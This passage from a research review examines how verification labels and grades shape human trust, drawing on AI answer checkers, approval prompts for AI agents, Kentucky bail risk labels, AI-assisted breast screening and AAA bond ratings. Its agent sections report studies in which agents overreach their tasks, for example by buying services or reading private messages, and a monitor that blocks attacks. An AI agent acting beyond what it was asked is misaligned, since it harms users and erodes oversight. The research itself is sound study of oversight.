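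The check was also weaker than its description implied. Irons and colleagues had instructed the second AI to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. An honest checker would probably have done better. The experiment is best read as a test of a "checked" mark that overstates the check behind it, and participants largely believed the mark. They trusted the AI that had written the answers more than the article group did, rating it 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1, but they didn't rate the checker as more trustworthy than other groups rated the article or the paragraphs.

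People seem to respond differently to evidence they can inspect than to an argument for the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 participants that varied whether a language model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

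The result is relevant to what should accompany a graded label, although explanations and sources are not graded labels themselves. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it any easier to check. In terms of the review threshold, a source lowers *c*, the effort of a check, so more items are worth checking. An explanation that just reassures people lowers only their estimate of *p*.

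Blanchard and colleagues also find that general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" have weak and mixed effects, whereas descriptions of where a system tends to fail are more promising. A grade attached to a particular claim is closer to the second kind of warning, so this finding modestly supports grading. But the evidence has a large gap, because all 18 studies in their review looked at whether people relied on the AI, while only six looked at whether people tried to verify anything and two at whether they were sceptical in the first place. The three need to be measured separately. The early trainees given misleading risk estimates, for example, were somewhat sceptical but followed the estimates anyway.

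### "AI-generated and academically verified"

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, students received AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides that a named tutor had checked against the course documents. The label read "AI-generated and academically verified". Producing and checking everything took about two and a half hours over five weeks.

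Dang and Nguyen compared examination marks in the two halves of the course before and after the materials appeared. The half with the materials gained 2.34 marks out of 50 relative to the other half, mostly because marks in the other half fell by 1.61. This average gain is no longer statistically significant under some calculations when three to five very low marks from the earlier year are left out. The effect on weaker students is more robust. The share of marks below 60%, an important boundary for British degrees, was 24.7 percentage points lower than the comparison predicts.

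These results don't isolate the label's effect, because the students got new materials and a label together, and nobody received the same materials unchecked or without the label's wording. The extra quizzes alone could explain much of the gain.

The evidence on how the label affected students' scrutiny comes from brief interviews and feedback from 36 of them. Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label gave students a reason to use the material without ending their own checking. One student said, "The verification made me more critical, not less". But another recalled half-listening for mistakes before noticing the label and said, "After that, I relaxed and actually learned", which suggests that this student stopped checking. That was sensible if the tutor had checked the material well. Dang and Nguyen did not plant an error to test whether students would catch it.

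Dang and Nguyen warn that such a label can stay in use after the checking behind it has stopped, for instance when the amount of AI material grows faster than the time the tutor has to check it, and that students might then be less careful than they should be. They recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when. The warning is plausible, especially given the result with the second AI's check, but they did not test it in their study.

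### What a missing label suggests

Labelling some items may change how people judge the unlabelled ones. If a website puts warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume it has checked the rest and found them true. Psychologists call this the implied-truth effect. An assurance report that marked only its failed claims could have the same effect.

The closest evidence on AI labels comes from *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), in which people judged whether claims were true while some of the accompanying images were labeled as AI-generated. Participants used the labels to judge claims with AI-generated images, even when some of those images were unlabeled. This mistakes the label's scope, because it describes only where the image came from, and a true claim can have an AI-generated image. Labels had no significant effect on participants' confidence, so those who made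 this mistake did not feel noticeably less sure of their answers.

Reliance on a label makes the implied-truth effect likely but does not prove it. The effect requires unlabelled images to gain credibility, and a gap in belief between labelled and unlabelled images could also arise because the labelled ones lost it. Only a comparison with people who see no labels at all can show which happened. The work on medical evidence is mixed, since Schneider's participants treated ungraded evidence as fairly good, while many of Holst's were suspicious of it. For an assurance report, a simple precaution is to list every claim within its scope and mark the ones that were not examined.

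### Approving what an agent does

AI agents often pause to ask a person for approval before taking a consequential action. Although the approval prompt is not a graded label, the guarantee behind an "enforced" verdict often depends on the person's answer to such a prompt, so the verdict may be only as reliable as that answer. In real use, some people stop answering these prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found 80 in which the user had switched to automatic approval.

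*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of approving an agent's actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were part of its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer let through the actions it classified as harmless and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

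| | Approve every action | AI reviewer first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved, of those that reached a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreaching actions that ran, of all attempted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent made a request, and they usually approved those requests. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. They also approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. All three groups nonetheless reported feeling highly in control.

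Yan does not claim that writing rules caused the higher approval rate at prompts, because the third group saw only a selected set of prompts. Anyone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so their likely refusals are missing from the 66.8%. For example, when the agent asked to read bank transactions, people with rules approved 15 of 23 prompts (65%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) among those who approved every action. If we count the ten people with a "never" rule as refusing and the two with an "allow" rule as approving, the rate for people with rules drops to 17 of 35 (49%). Selection may therefore account for more than half the gap for that request.

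Selection explains less across all seven actions. With user-written rules, 60.4% of overreaching actions ran, counting those that "never" blocked in the total. That is 20 percentage points more than in the group that approved each action. Although 19 of the 35 people with rules joined after Yan stopped assigning participants at random, the gap was slightly larger among those who joined earlier. The comparison is sound enough to conclude that the design as a whole protected people less. It doesn't show which part of the design was responsible, because people with rules also saw fewer prompts, made some decisions earlier and used only four broad categories.

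Overreach is not always harmful. All 31 people with an "ask" rule for sending information let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, as did 88% of those who had to approve every action. Many participants may have liked the idea. No real money or messages were at stake, which also made approving easier.

If writing rules does make people readier to approve requests, the retailer's gate could work perfectly and still leave the firm worse off. A rule that the agent must ask before any refund above $100 guarantees only that a person sees the request. If having written the rule reassures that person, they might approve 67 of every 100 overreaching requests instead of 40, and more improper refunds could go out than before the gate was installed. The "enforced" label would still be accurate, so it should come with a statement of whether the mechanism blocks an action or only asks a person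 to approve it. That statement is needed even if writing rules has no effect on approvals, because 40% is already a high approval rate.

Yan also built a working gate, in which a language model categorizes each tool from its description. In simulations, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered, and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the gate might make fewer errors on an ordinary collection. These errors didn't affect the participants' results, because Yan had assigned the categories by hand.

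### Showing what the action would accomplish

People approve too much partly because an approval prompt may not contain what they need to know. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains raw invoice rows, which nothing in the request reveals.

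Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
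| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last interface shows a sentence above the buttons saying, for instance, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. Links below the sentence open the logged steps it is based on. The volunteer decides whether sending the attachment would break the instructions.

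Most of the improvement came from showing evidence. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when the full log replaced the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the interface stated the consequence. After adjustment, the estimate for the second reduction is 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase, so stating the consequence may have had no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either interface.

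The extra evidence seems to have improved people's judgement, unlike the second AI's check. If refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a legitimate one is a false alarm, *d′* rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the stated consequence. Volunteers were also somewhat more willing to refuse when they had the extra evidence. These are rough figures from pooled answers, and with 20 people per interface they could easily change.

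Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is far more than normal. If only one in a hundred were unsafe and people's error rates stayed the same, people using the best interface to review 10,000 requests would approve 24 of the 100 unsafe ones and refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones. About 19 of every 20 refusals would be mistakes. People would surely start approving more, as the participants with unreliable alarms did, and developers see the same habituation in code review.

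A monitor behind the interface tracks where each file's contents came from and gives one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. These verdicts are a graded label, but the volunteers never saw them, so the experiment does not test how people act on them. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without people, as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. For one agent, the share of attacks that led to a forbidden action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When only part of the agent's activity was visible to the monitor, blocking unknowns reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing unknowns to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

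Every statement that the volunteers read was accurate, because the experiment tested whether arranging true facts helps. Nobody has tested what happens when the statement is wrong. In a separate set of 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, called six unknown and passed seven as allowed. In cases like those seven, a reviewer might read a clear, confident statement that leaves out the forbidden part. A careful reviewer could find the omission by following the links to the evidence, but the statement is meant to save people from reconstructing the history themselves. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong statement could produce the automation bias they are trying to prevent, and they call for an experiment with deliberately wrong and incomplete ones. Irons and colleagues' participants accepted some 60% of wrong answers after reading a confident justification, which is a reason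 to expect that many reviewers would miss errors in the statements.

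## Judges given low, moderate and high risk labels

Judges who set bail have to answer in public for bad decisions, unlike the participants in the experiments on AI output. In Kentucky, judges see a label of low, moderate or high risk when they make this decision. Like a BI-RADS category, the label rates the case itself, here by how likely the defendant is to miss court or be rearrested before trial.

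*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the single method Kentucky used to score defendants from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points. Being charged while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and having no verified local address for the past year added 2. A total of 0 to 5 made the defendant "low" risk, 6 to 13 "moderate" and 14 to 24 "high".

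A defendant with a pending case (7 points), no verified address (2), a misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, which is labeled moderate risk. One earlier felony conviction would raise the score to 14, making the label high risk. The judge usually decided by telephone in a few minutes and heard only the label, not the score or a probability.

A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 changed how judges used the risk scores without changing how defendants were scored. It required officers to report the label, which they had previously been free to omit. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, it also recommended release without money bail, the sum a defendant must put up to leave jail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, even one as brief as "flight risk."

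About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had been waiving money bail in fewer than a third. The legislature recommended leniency for scores below 14, whereas a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The risk scores don't determine where the cut-off should be, so the recommendation reflected a policy about how much risk to accept.

### Four points instead of 37

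Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared what judges did with what the law recommended. Before the reform, 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got out of jail before trial. Following the recommendation every time would have raised that rate to 100%. It actually rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below where it started.

Some judges waived money bail for more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge waived it for 37%, overruling the recommendation about two times in three. The Intercept reports that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores and that nobody oversaw how they used them.

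Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Stevenson, commenting in The Intercept on a 2019 study with a similar finding, said that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. That may well be right, but court records don't show how judges understood the word. Kentucky's judges varied widely, so part of the gap could also come from which judges Black defendants appeared before.

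Judging by these figures, the label seems to have failed, at least as a way to reduce jail populations. Albright studied the same reform but asked only whether the recommendation had any effect of its own.

### Two theories of a recommendation

Kentucky judges could already hear a defendant's risk label before June 2011. If a recommendation of "release without money bail" works by telling the judge that the defendant is low or moderate risk, as one theory has it, the recommendation should have changed nothing.

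The other theory is that a recommendation changes who takes the blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone needlessly, because a person in jail has no chance to show that release would have been safe. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can blame the legislature when a released person commits a crime.

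Albright puts this into a small model. Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, and let *B* be the blame the judge would then face. Money bail leads to detention with probability *q*, and the judge attaches a cost *K* to detaining someone. The judge sets money bail when *pB* is greater than *qK*, or

*p* > *qK*/*B*.

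This has the same form as the review threshold, with blame in place of the loss from a missed fault. With invented figures of *q* = 0.5, *K* = 1 and *B* = 10, the judge sets money bail whenever *p* is above 5%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 10%. A judge who estimates a 7% chance of misconduct would then set money bail before the law but not after it.

The blame theory therefore predicts more lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones.

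### Testing the theories

Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The same law had required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out because this requirement would have changed the mix of people in jail.

The simplest comparison, called differences-in-differences, subtracts the change among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation over the same months, from the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The recommendation appears to have raised that share by 15 percentage points, or about 50%. An appendix table with a somewhat larger sample gives 16 or 17 points. The rise occurred at every score from 0 to 13.

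The method assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the law. They had done so before the law, but Albright had less than three months of earlier data because Kentucky had changed its scoring that March. Still, the jump came as soon as the law took effect, and high-risk defendants had no similar jump.

A second comparison covers only defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is hardly different from someone with 14, but only the person with 13 gets the recommendation. However, the label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at the cut-off, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction jumps from about 40% to 60%. Both were equally true before the law, so Albright measured the gap in lenient bail at the cut-off before and after the law and took the difference between the two gaps.

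| Cut-off | What changes there | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Label, felony record and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The effect in the first row is 6.2 percentage points. Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants who scored 14 points, so this is an increase of nearly 40%. An earlier version of Albright's paper reported a difference of 7.6 percentage points, so the estimate depends somewhat on the statistical method.

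Both comparisons are limited because officers didn't have to mention the label before the law took effect, so some judges may have decided without it. For those judges, the reform added new information as well as a recommendation, which makes the 50% figure an upper bound.

The second row of the table helps separate the label's effect from the recommendation's. The recommendation is the same on both sides of the low–moderate line, so any gap there should come from the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had been using the label in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). At the moderate–high line, the label's full effect is then at most 8.1 points (6.5/0.8), and the reform added a fifth of that, or at most 1.6 points. Subtracting this from 6.2 leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation alone, which Albright reports as a 30–40% increase for marginal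 cases.

The bounds are uncertain because they treat the 80% as exact. The difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant, so the true share could be 100%, or much lower than 80%. If judges had used the label in 60% of cases, the lower bound would be about 1.9 points by the same calculation, and at 50% it would be zero.

Albright's last test avoids this arithmetic. It covers people arrested for a misdemeanor who scored 0, with no pending case, no missed court date and no convictions. Before the law, judges waived money bail for 66% of these defendants. Afterward the rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, since any judge could already see that these defendants were low risk and would learn almost nothing from the label.

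### How a 4-point rise and a 50% rise can both be true

The two studies seem to conflict largely because they count different things. Albright counted decisions to waive money bail, while Stevenson and Doleac's 4 points refer to people who got out of jail. Many people get out after a judge sets money bail, through means such as paying the whole sum, paying 10% of it or pledging property, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*. Waiving money bail for a defendant who would have paid it saves that person money but doesn't change the release rate.

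Some defendants who face money bail still leave jail, so moving defendants to lenient bail raises the release rate by less than the share moved. Before the law, about 31 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail, and 63 left jail. If all 31 left, then so did 32 of the 69 who faced money bail, and the other 37 stayed in jail. Suppose the law then moved 15 typical defendants from money bail to lenient bail. About eight of them would otherwise have stayed in jail, so the release rate would rise by roughly 8 percentage points.

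Judges may have waived bail mainly for people who could have paid it, which could explain the difference between 8 points and 4. The samples also differ. Albright excluded the offences that now led to a citation. In data that include them, the release rate could fall simply because the easiest cases no longer reached the jail. Albright's data end in June 2013, whereas Stevenson and Doleac followed the release rate into later years, when it dropped.

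The results from the two lines of research are nearly the same when they count the same thing. According to The Intercept, Stevenson's 2018 study found that release without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months after the reform, close to Albright's 15. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. The 15-point rise is also a 50% increase because so few defendants got lenient bail before the reform.

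### Following a grade without believing it

In the alarm experiments, participants lost the same number of points for a miss whether or not the alarm had misled them. Outside the laboratory, the penalty for a mistake can depend on whether the person followed the advice. A grade can then change people's decisions without changing their beliefs, because following it protects them if the decision turns out to be wrong.

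Suppose the retailer's manager privately doubts the "proven" claim about refunds. If the manager approves the agent and refunds go wrong, the report is a good excuse. Delaying the launch to check a claim marked "proven" would be harder to explain. The manager may therefore skip a warranted check, which counts as over-trust even though the manager never trusted the grade. Publishing the grade's true error rate would not solve this problem, because the manager's estimate did not cause it. In signal detection terms, blame moves the cut-off, *c*, but does not change *d′*.

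A label can also discourage approval by exposing the overseer to blame. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. The calls came partly because the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. An overseer who approves an "unverified" claim might face similar criticism, and more of it than if the claim had no grade. Kentucky's law recommended only leniency, so Albright's figures don't measure this effect.

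Whether such protection does harm depends on the threshold people would otherwise use. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that when only lenient mistakes are visible, decision-makers may be harsher than is good for society. A recommendation can correct this. Kentucky's legislators evidently hoped it would, and some of the WHO panels that called weakly supported advice "strong" had a similar aim. How well the correction works depends on the cut-off its designers choose.

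### Other explanations

Albright's results suggest that the recommendation did more than repeat the risk label. Albright claims only that the evidence is consistent with judges avoiding blame, and it doesn't prove that they were.

The recommendation could have changed judges' beliefs about risk in a way the model leaves out. Nobody had told them what chance of misconduct "moderate" stood for, so when the legislature recommended release for moderate-risk defendants, a judge might have inferred that these defendants were safer than the word suggested. But this is a poor explanation for the 15-point rise among people with a misdemeanor charge and a score of 0, because judges already knew they were safe.

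Those cases do not rule out a default effect. People often stay with whatever option applies unless they object, and the law had made release without money bail the default. Saving effort seems a weaker explanation, because an override took only a few words and the median judge overrode most of the time. Some judges may also have thought they owed a statute some respect, regardless of who would be blamed.

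The blame theory does not easily explain why the effect faded. The law stayed in force, so its protection should have lasted, unless judges learned from a few bad cases that the public blamed them anyway. A default's influence might fade as judges get used to overriding it. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, which makes the later years hard to interpret.

### Virginia, New Jersey and immigration detention

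Virginia appears to be a counterexample. In 2002 it adopted a tool to identify low-risk, nonviolent offenders whom judges could divert from prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac report that the diversion rate barely changed, from 34% to 33%, and that the median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended. *Judging Risk* also found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool and were divided in their attitudes to it.

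But Virginia judges had two pieces of official advice, because the tool applied only to offenders for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommended prison or jail. A judge could lock someone up and cite the guidelines, or divert them and cite the tool. If advice influences judges by protecting them from blame, two contradictory recommendations should largely cancel out. Stevenson and Doleac do not test this explanation, and they note that some judges may have lacked alternatives to jail.

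New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. Stevenson and Doleac stress that New Jersey's judges are appointed by governors, and that two governors in a row had championed reform, while Kentucky's judges must win elections. Fear of being blamed for releasing defendants could help explain the difference between the states, but New Jersey changed many things at once.

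In other courts, advice clearly influences judges, though it is hard to say why. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city, where release rates dropped sharply at the score where the advice switched from release to detention. They also found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A judge who followed that algorithm only to protect themselves would therefore usually have made more accurate decisions.

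Albright also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who studied miscalculated sentencing guidelines. Erroneous recommendations, whether too high or too low, still affected the sentences defendants received. A judge who followed one may have wanted cover from blame or may simply have trusted the arithmetic.

Hausman (2024), as summarised by Albright, found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool, the reverse of what happened in Kentucky. Immigration officers aren't elected, so this suggests that recommendations can have a large effect even on officials who don't fear voters, although the officers may fear their superiors just as much. But the agency changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so some of the fall may reflect new information.

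A more direct test would vary who can see the recommendation. If only the judge sees it, it can't protect the judge from blame, but it can still provide information, serve as a default and save effort. If judges followed private recommendations as often as public ones, that would count against the blame theory. Researchers could also study judges close to an election, who tend to sentence more harshly, according to Stevenson and Doleac. If the theory is right, a lenient recommendation should affect these judges most.

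## Grades in everyday use in breast screening, bond markets, browsers and code review

Probably the best test so far of a graded label in daily work comes from breast screening in Sweden. Researchers could use the country's cancer registry, which covers the women whom radiologists send home as well as those they call back. Kentucky judges' decisions are harder to study, because no one can learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved after release. The evidence from bond investors, web users and people who review AI-written code is weaker than the screening evidence, but it also comes from real decisions.

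### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe MASAI, a Swedish trial in which an AI risk score determined whether a second radiologist read the images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

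The radiologists could see the score as they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to reveal these marks only after examining the images themselves. Sixteen radiologists did all the reading, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
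| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening took 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. The AI group had more cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue (68 compared with 45), but no more of the low-grade kind, which is least likely to become dangerous.

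The trial's main test was the last row of the table, which counts what doctors call interval cancers. These tend to be aggressive. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. They narrowly did so, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is too strong because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

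The better evidence of a benefit is that screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. Even this difference may slightly overstate the benefit, because each harmless cancer that screening finds raises the percentage without preventing an interval cancer.

The score itself separated the women very well. Among the first 40,000 in the AI group, the results were:

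| Score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |

A second reading is worth much more at the top of this scale, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that each radiologist independently finds 80% of the visible cancers. The second reader then finds an extra cancer in about every 83 sets of images with a score of 10, and in about every 25,000 with a score of 1 to 7. At 50 sets an hour, each extra cancer takes under two hours of work to find at a score of 10 and about 500 hours at a score of 1 to 7. The 80% is invented, but the contrast would hold for any plausible figure.

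The radiologists also kept their own judgement. The software flagged the riskiest 1.2% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of the women. This is encouraging, because a wrong AI category had misled even very experienced radiologists in the laboratory. But the laboratory suggestions were deliberately wrong, whereas MASAI used a real system that was usually right about which women were at low risk.

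### What the breast-screening trial leaves open

MASAI tested several changes together, so its results cannot show how much of the benefit came from the grade. The AI group differed from the other group in the number of readers, the visible score and the marks on the images. The marks may have contributed more than the score to the extra cancers detected. Hernström and colleagues hoped that the score would also make radiologists more willing to recall women when the risk was high and less willing when it was low. In signal detection terms, this is a deliberate change in the cut-off, *c*. A trial that hid the score from some readers but kept the number of readers the same would show whether the score has this effect.

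The trial is also weak evidence for having ten grades. It assigned readers using a single cut-off, between 9 and 10, so a two-grade label would have led to the same assignments.

A radiologist who took a low score to mean that no cancer would appear before the next screening would be reading too much into it. In Norwegian data from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to only 45% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. The other 55% scored lower and would have had one reader under MASAI's rule. A second reader would have caught few of them, because most interval cancers leave no strong sign on the earlier mammogram.

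The meaning of the score also depends on the software version and the population. A newer version scored 93.5% of the cancers found at screening as 10, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. The manufacturer had set the scale so that about a tenth of women would get each score, but in the trial's first 40,000 AI-supported screenings, 21% got a 1 and only 7% got a 10. A clinic that adopts the cut-off without checking it locally may have a different workload and miss a different number of cancers.

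An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of machine, and that its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Over-reliance might also take longer to develop than the 20 months of the trial. If anything, the early results suggest that radiologists were not becoming over-reliant, since the gain in detection was 20% in the first analysis and 29% in the full one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the system well as they saw which of the women they had called back had cancer. This is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance.

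### Whether investors looked behind AAA

In MASAI, somebody looked at every image, whatever its score, but investors in mortgage-backed securities could rely on the rating alone. These bonds give investors a share of the repayments on thousands of home loans. Issuers divided each pool of loans into layers. Losses fell on the lowest layer first, so the top layer was the safest and usually got the highest rating, AAA.

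Adelino's *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009) tested whether American investors looked beyond the rating, using each bond's spread, the interest it pays above a benchmark rate. Suppose two bonds are rated AAA, but one will probably lose 0.1% a year and the other 0.5%. An investor who has studied the loans behind the bonds will want about 0.4 percentage points more interest from the second, while one who has looked only at the rating will accept the same spread on both. If enough investors study the loans, the spread at the time of sale should predict which AAA bonds later perform poorly.

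*The predictive strength of MBS yield spreads during asset bubbles* (Deku, Kara and Semeyutin, 2020) summarises US findings by Adelino and later researchers that yield spreads predicted downgrades and defaults among bonds with the same rating, but did so better for the lower grades than for AAA.

This is a very direct real-world test of over-trust in a top grade, because the investors had money at stake, the lower grades provide a comparison, and the housing crash later showed which bonds were bad. Investors seem to have examined bonds more closely when the grade implied some risk than when it implied almost none.

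Some of that difference would be sensible, since checking is worth less when a fault is less likely. It became a problem because the top grade had become less reliable. Rating standards for American mortgage securities slipped between 2005 and the middle of 2007, so an AAA bond from 2006 deserved more scrutiny than one from 2003. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA layers it had rated in one especially complicated product that repackaged other asset-backed securities.

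Other evidence also suggests that investors missed differences among AAA bonds. Bonds from more complex deals defaulted more often, and among AAA bonds, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with 17% more defaults. Yet the more complex deals did not pay higher yields. Either investors did not look for these differences, or they looked and could not detect them. We can't tell which from the yield spreads, but in both cases they relied on the rating.

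Capital rules gave investors another reason to accept an AAA rating. Banks and other regulated investors had to set aside less capital against highly rated bonds, so they could benefit from an AAA rating even if they doubted it. Similarly, the Kentucky judges may have followed a recommendation because it protected them from blame.

The same AAA grade might have been good enough for one bondholder and dangerously wrong for another, depending on how much each had borrowed to buy the bonds. By the end of 2013, AAA bonds backed by American home loans without a government-sponsored guarantee had lost about 2.3% of their value on average. A pension fund that had bought them with its own money could absorb that loss. A bank that had put up only three cents of its own for every dollar of bonds would have lost about three-quarters of its capital.

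### Evidence from Europe and from changing the rules

Deku and colleagues repeated the test in Europe and got nearly the opposite result. They took 4,203 mortgage-backed securities sold in twelve countries between 1999 and June 2007, and recorded whether any of the three main agencies had downgraded each one by the end of 2014. They then estimated the odds of a downgrade from the spread, adjusting for the original rating, the year of sale and how long the bond would take to repay. Spreads predicted downgrades best for AAA bonds, and better during credit and housing bubbles than at other times. Among AAA bonds, higher spreads also went with bigger downgrades.

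Deku and colleagues suggest that European investors may have been more careful because their market was young and, unlike the American one, had little government involvement. But they measured downgrades, not losses, and counted even a single-step downgrade. Their follow-up period also includes the euro crisis, when the agencies downgraded several governments along with many of the bonds from their countries. The basic model doesn't adjust for country, so the spreads may partly have predicted which countries would get into trouble. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that investors always trust AAA ratings blindly.

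Deku and colleagues cite research that rating agencies favoured large issuers in the United States with better ratings, and that investors demanded higher spreads on these issuers' bonds than on equally rated bonds from smaller issuers. Here too, investors apparently knew something about how issuers obtained their ratings and discounted some of them.

After the crash, Congress tried to reduce official reliance on credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules and find other standards of creditworthiness. This removed part of the regulatory advantage of a top rating, but investors could still use ratings, and many private contracts still referred to them.

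Replacing a grade does not automatically make people more careful. US state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities and used loss estimates from outside firms instead. In *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* (2022), Becker, Opp and Saidi found that this change removed the capital buffer against unexpected losses on these securities, and that insurers then became much more likely to keep bonds after a downgrade.

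### The company name beside the web address

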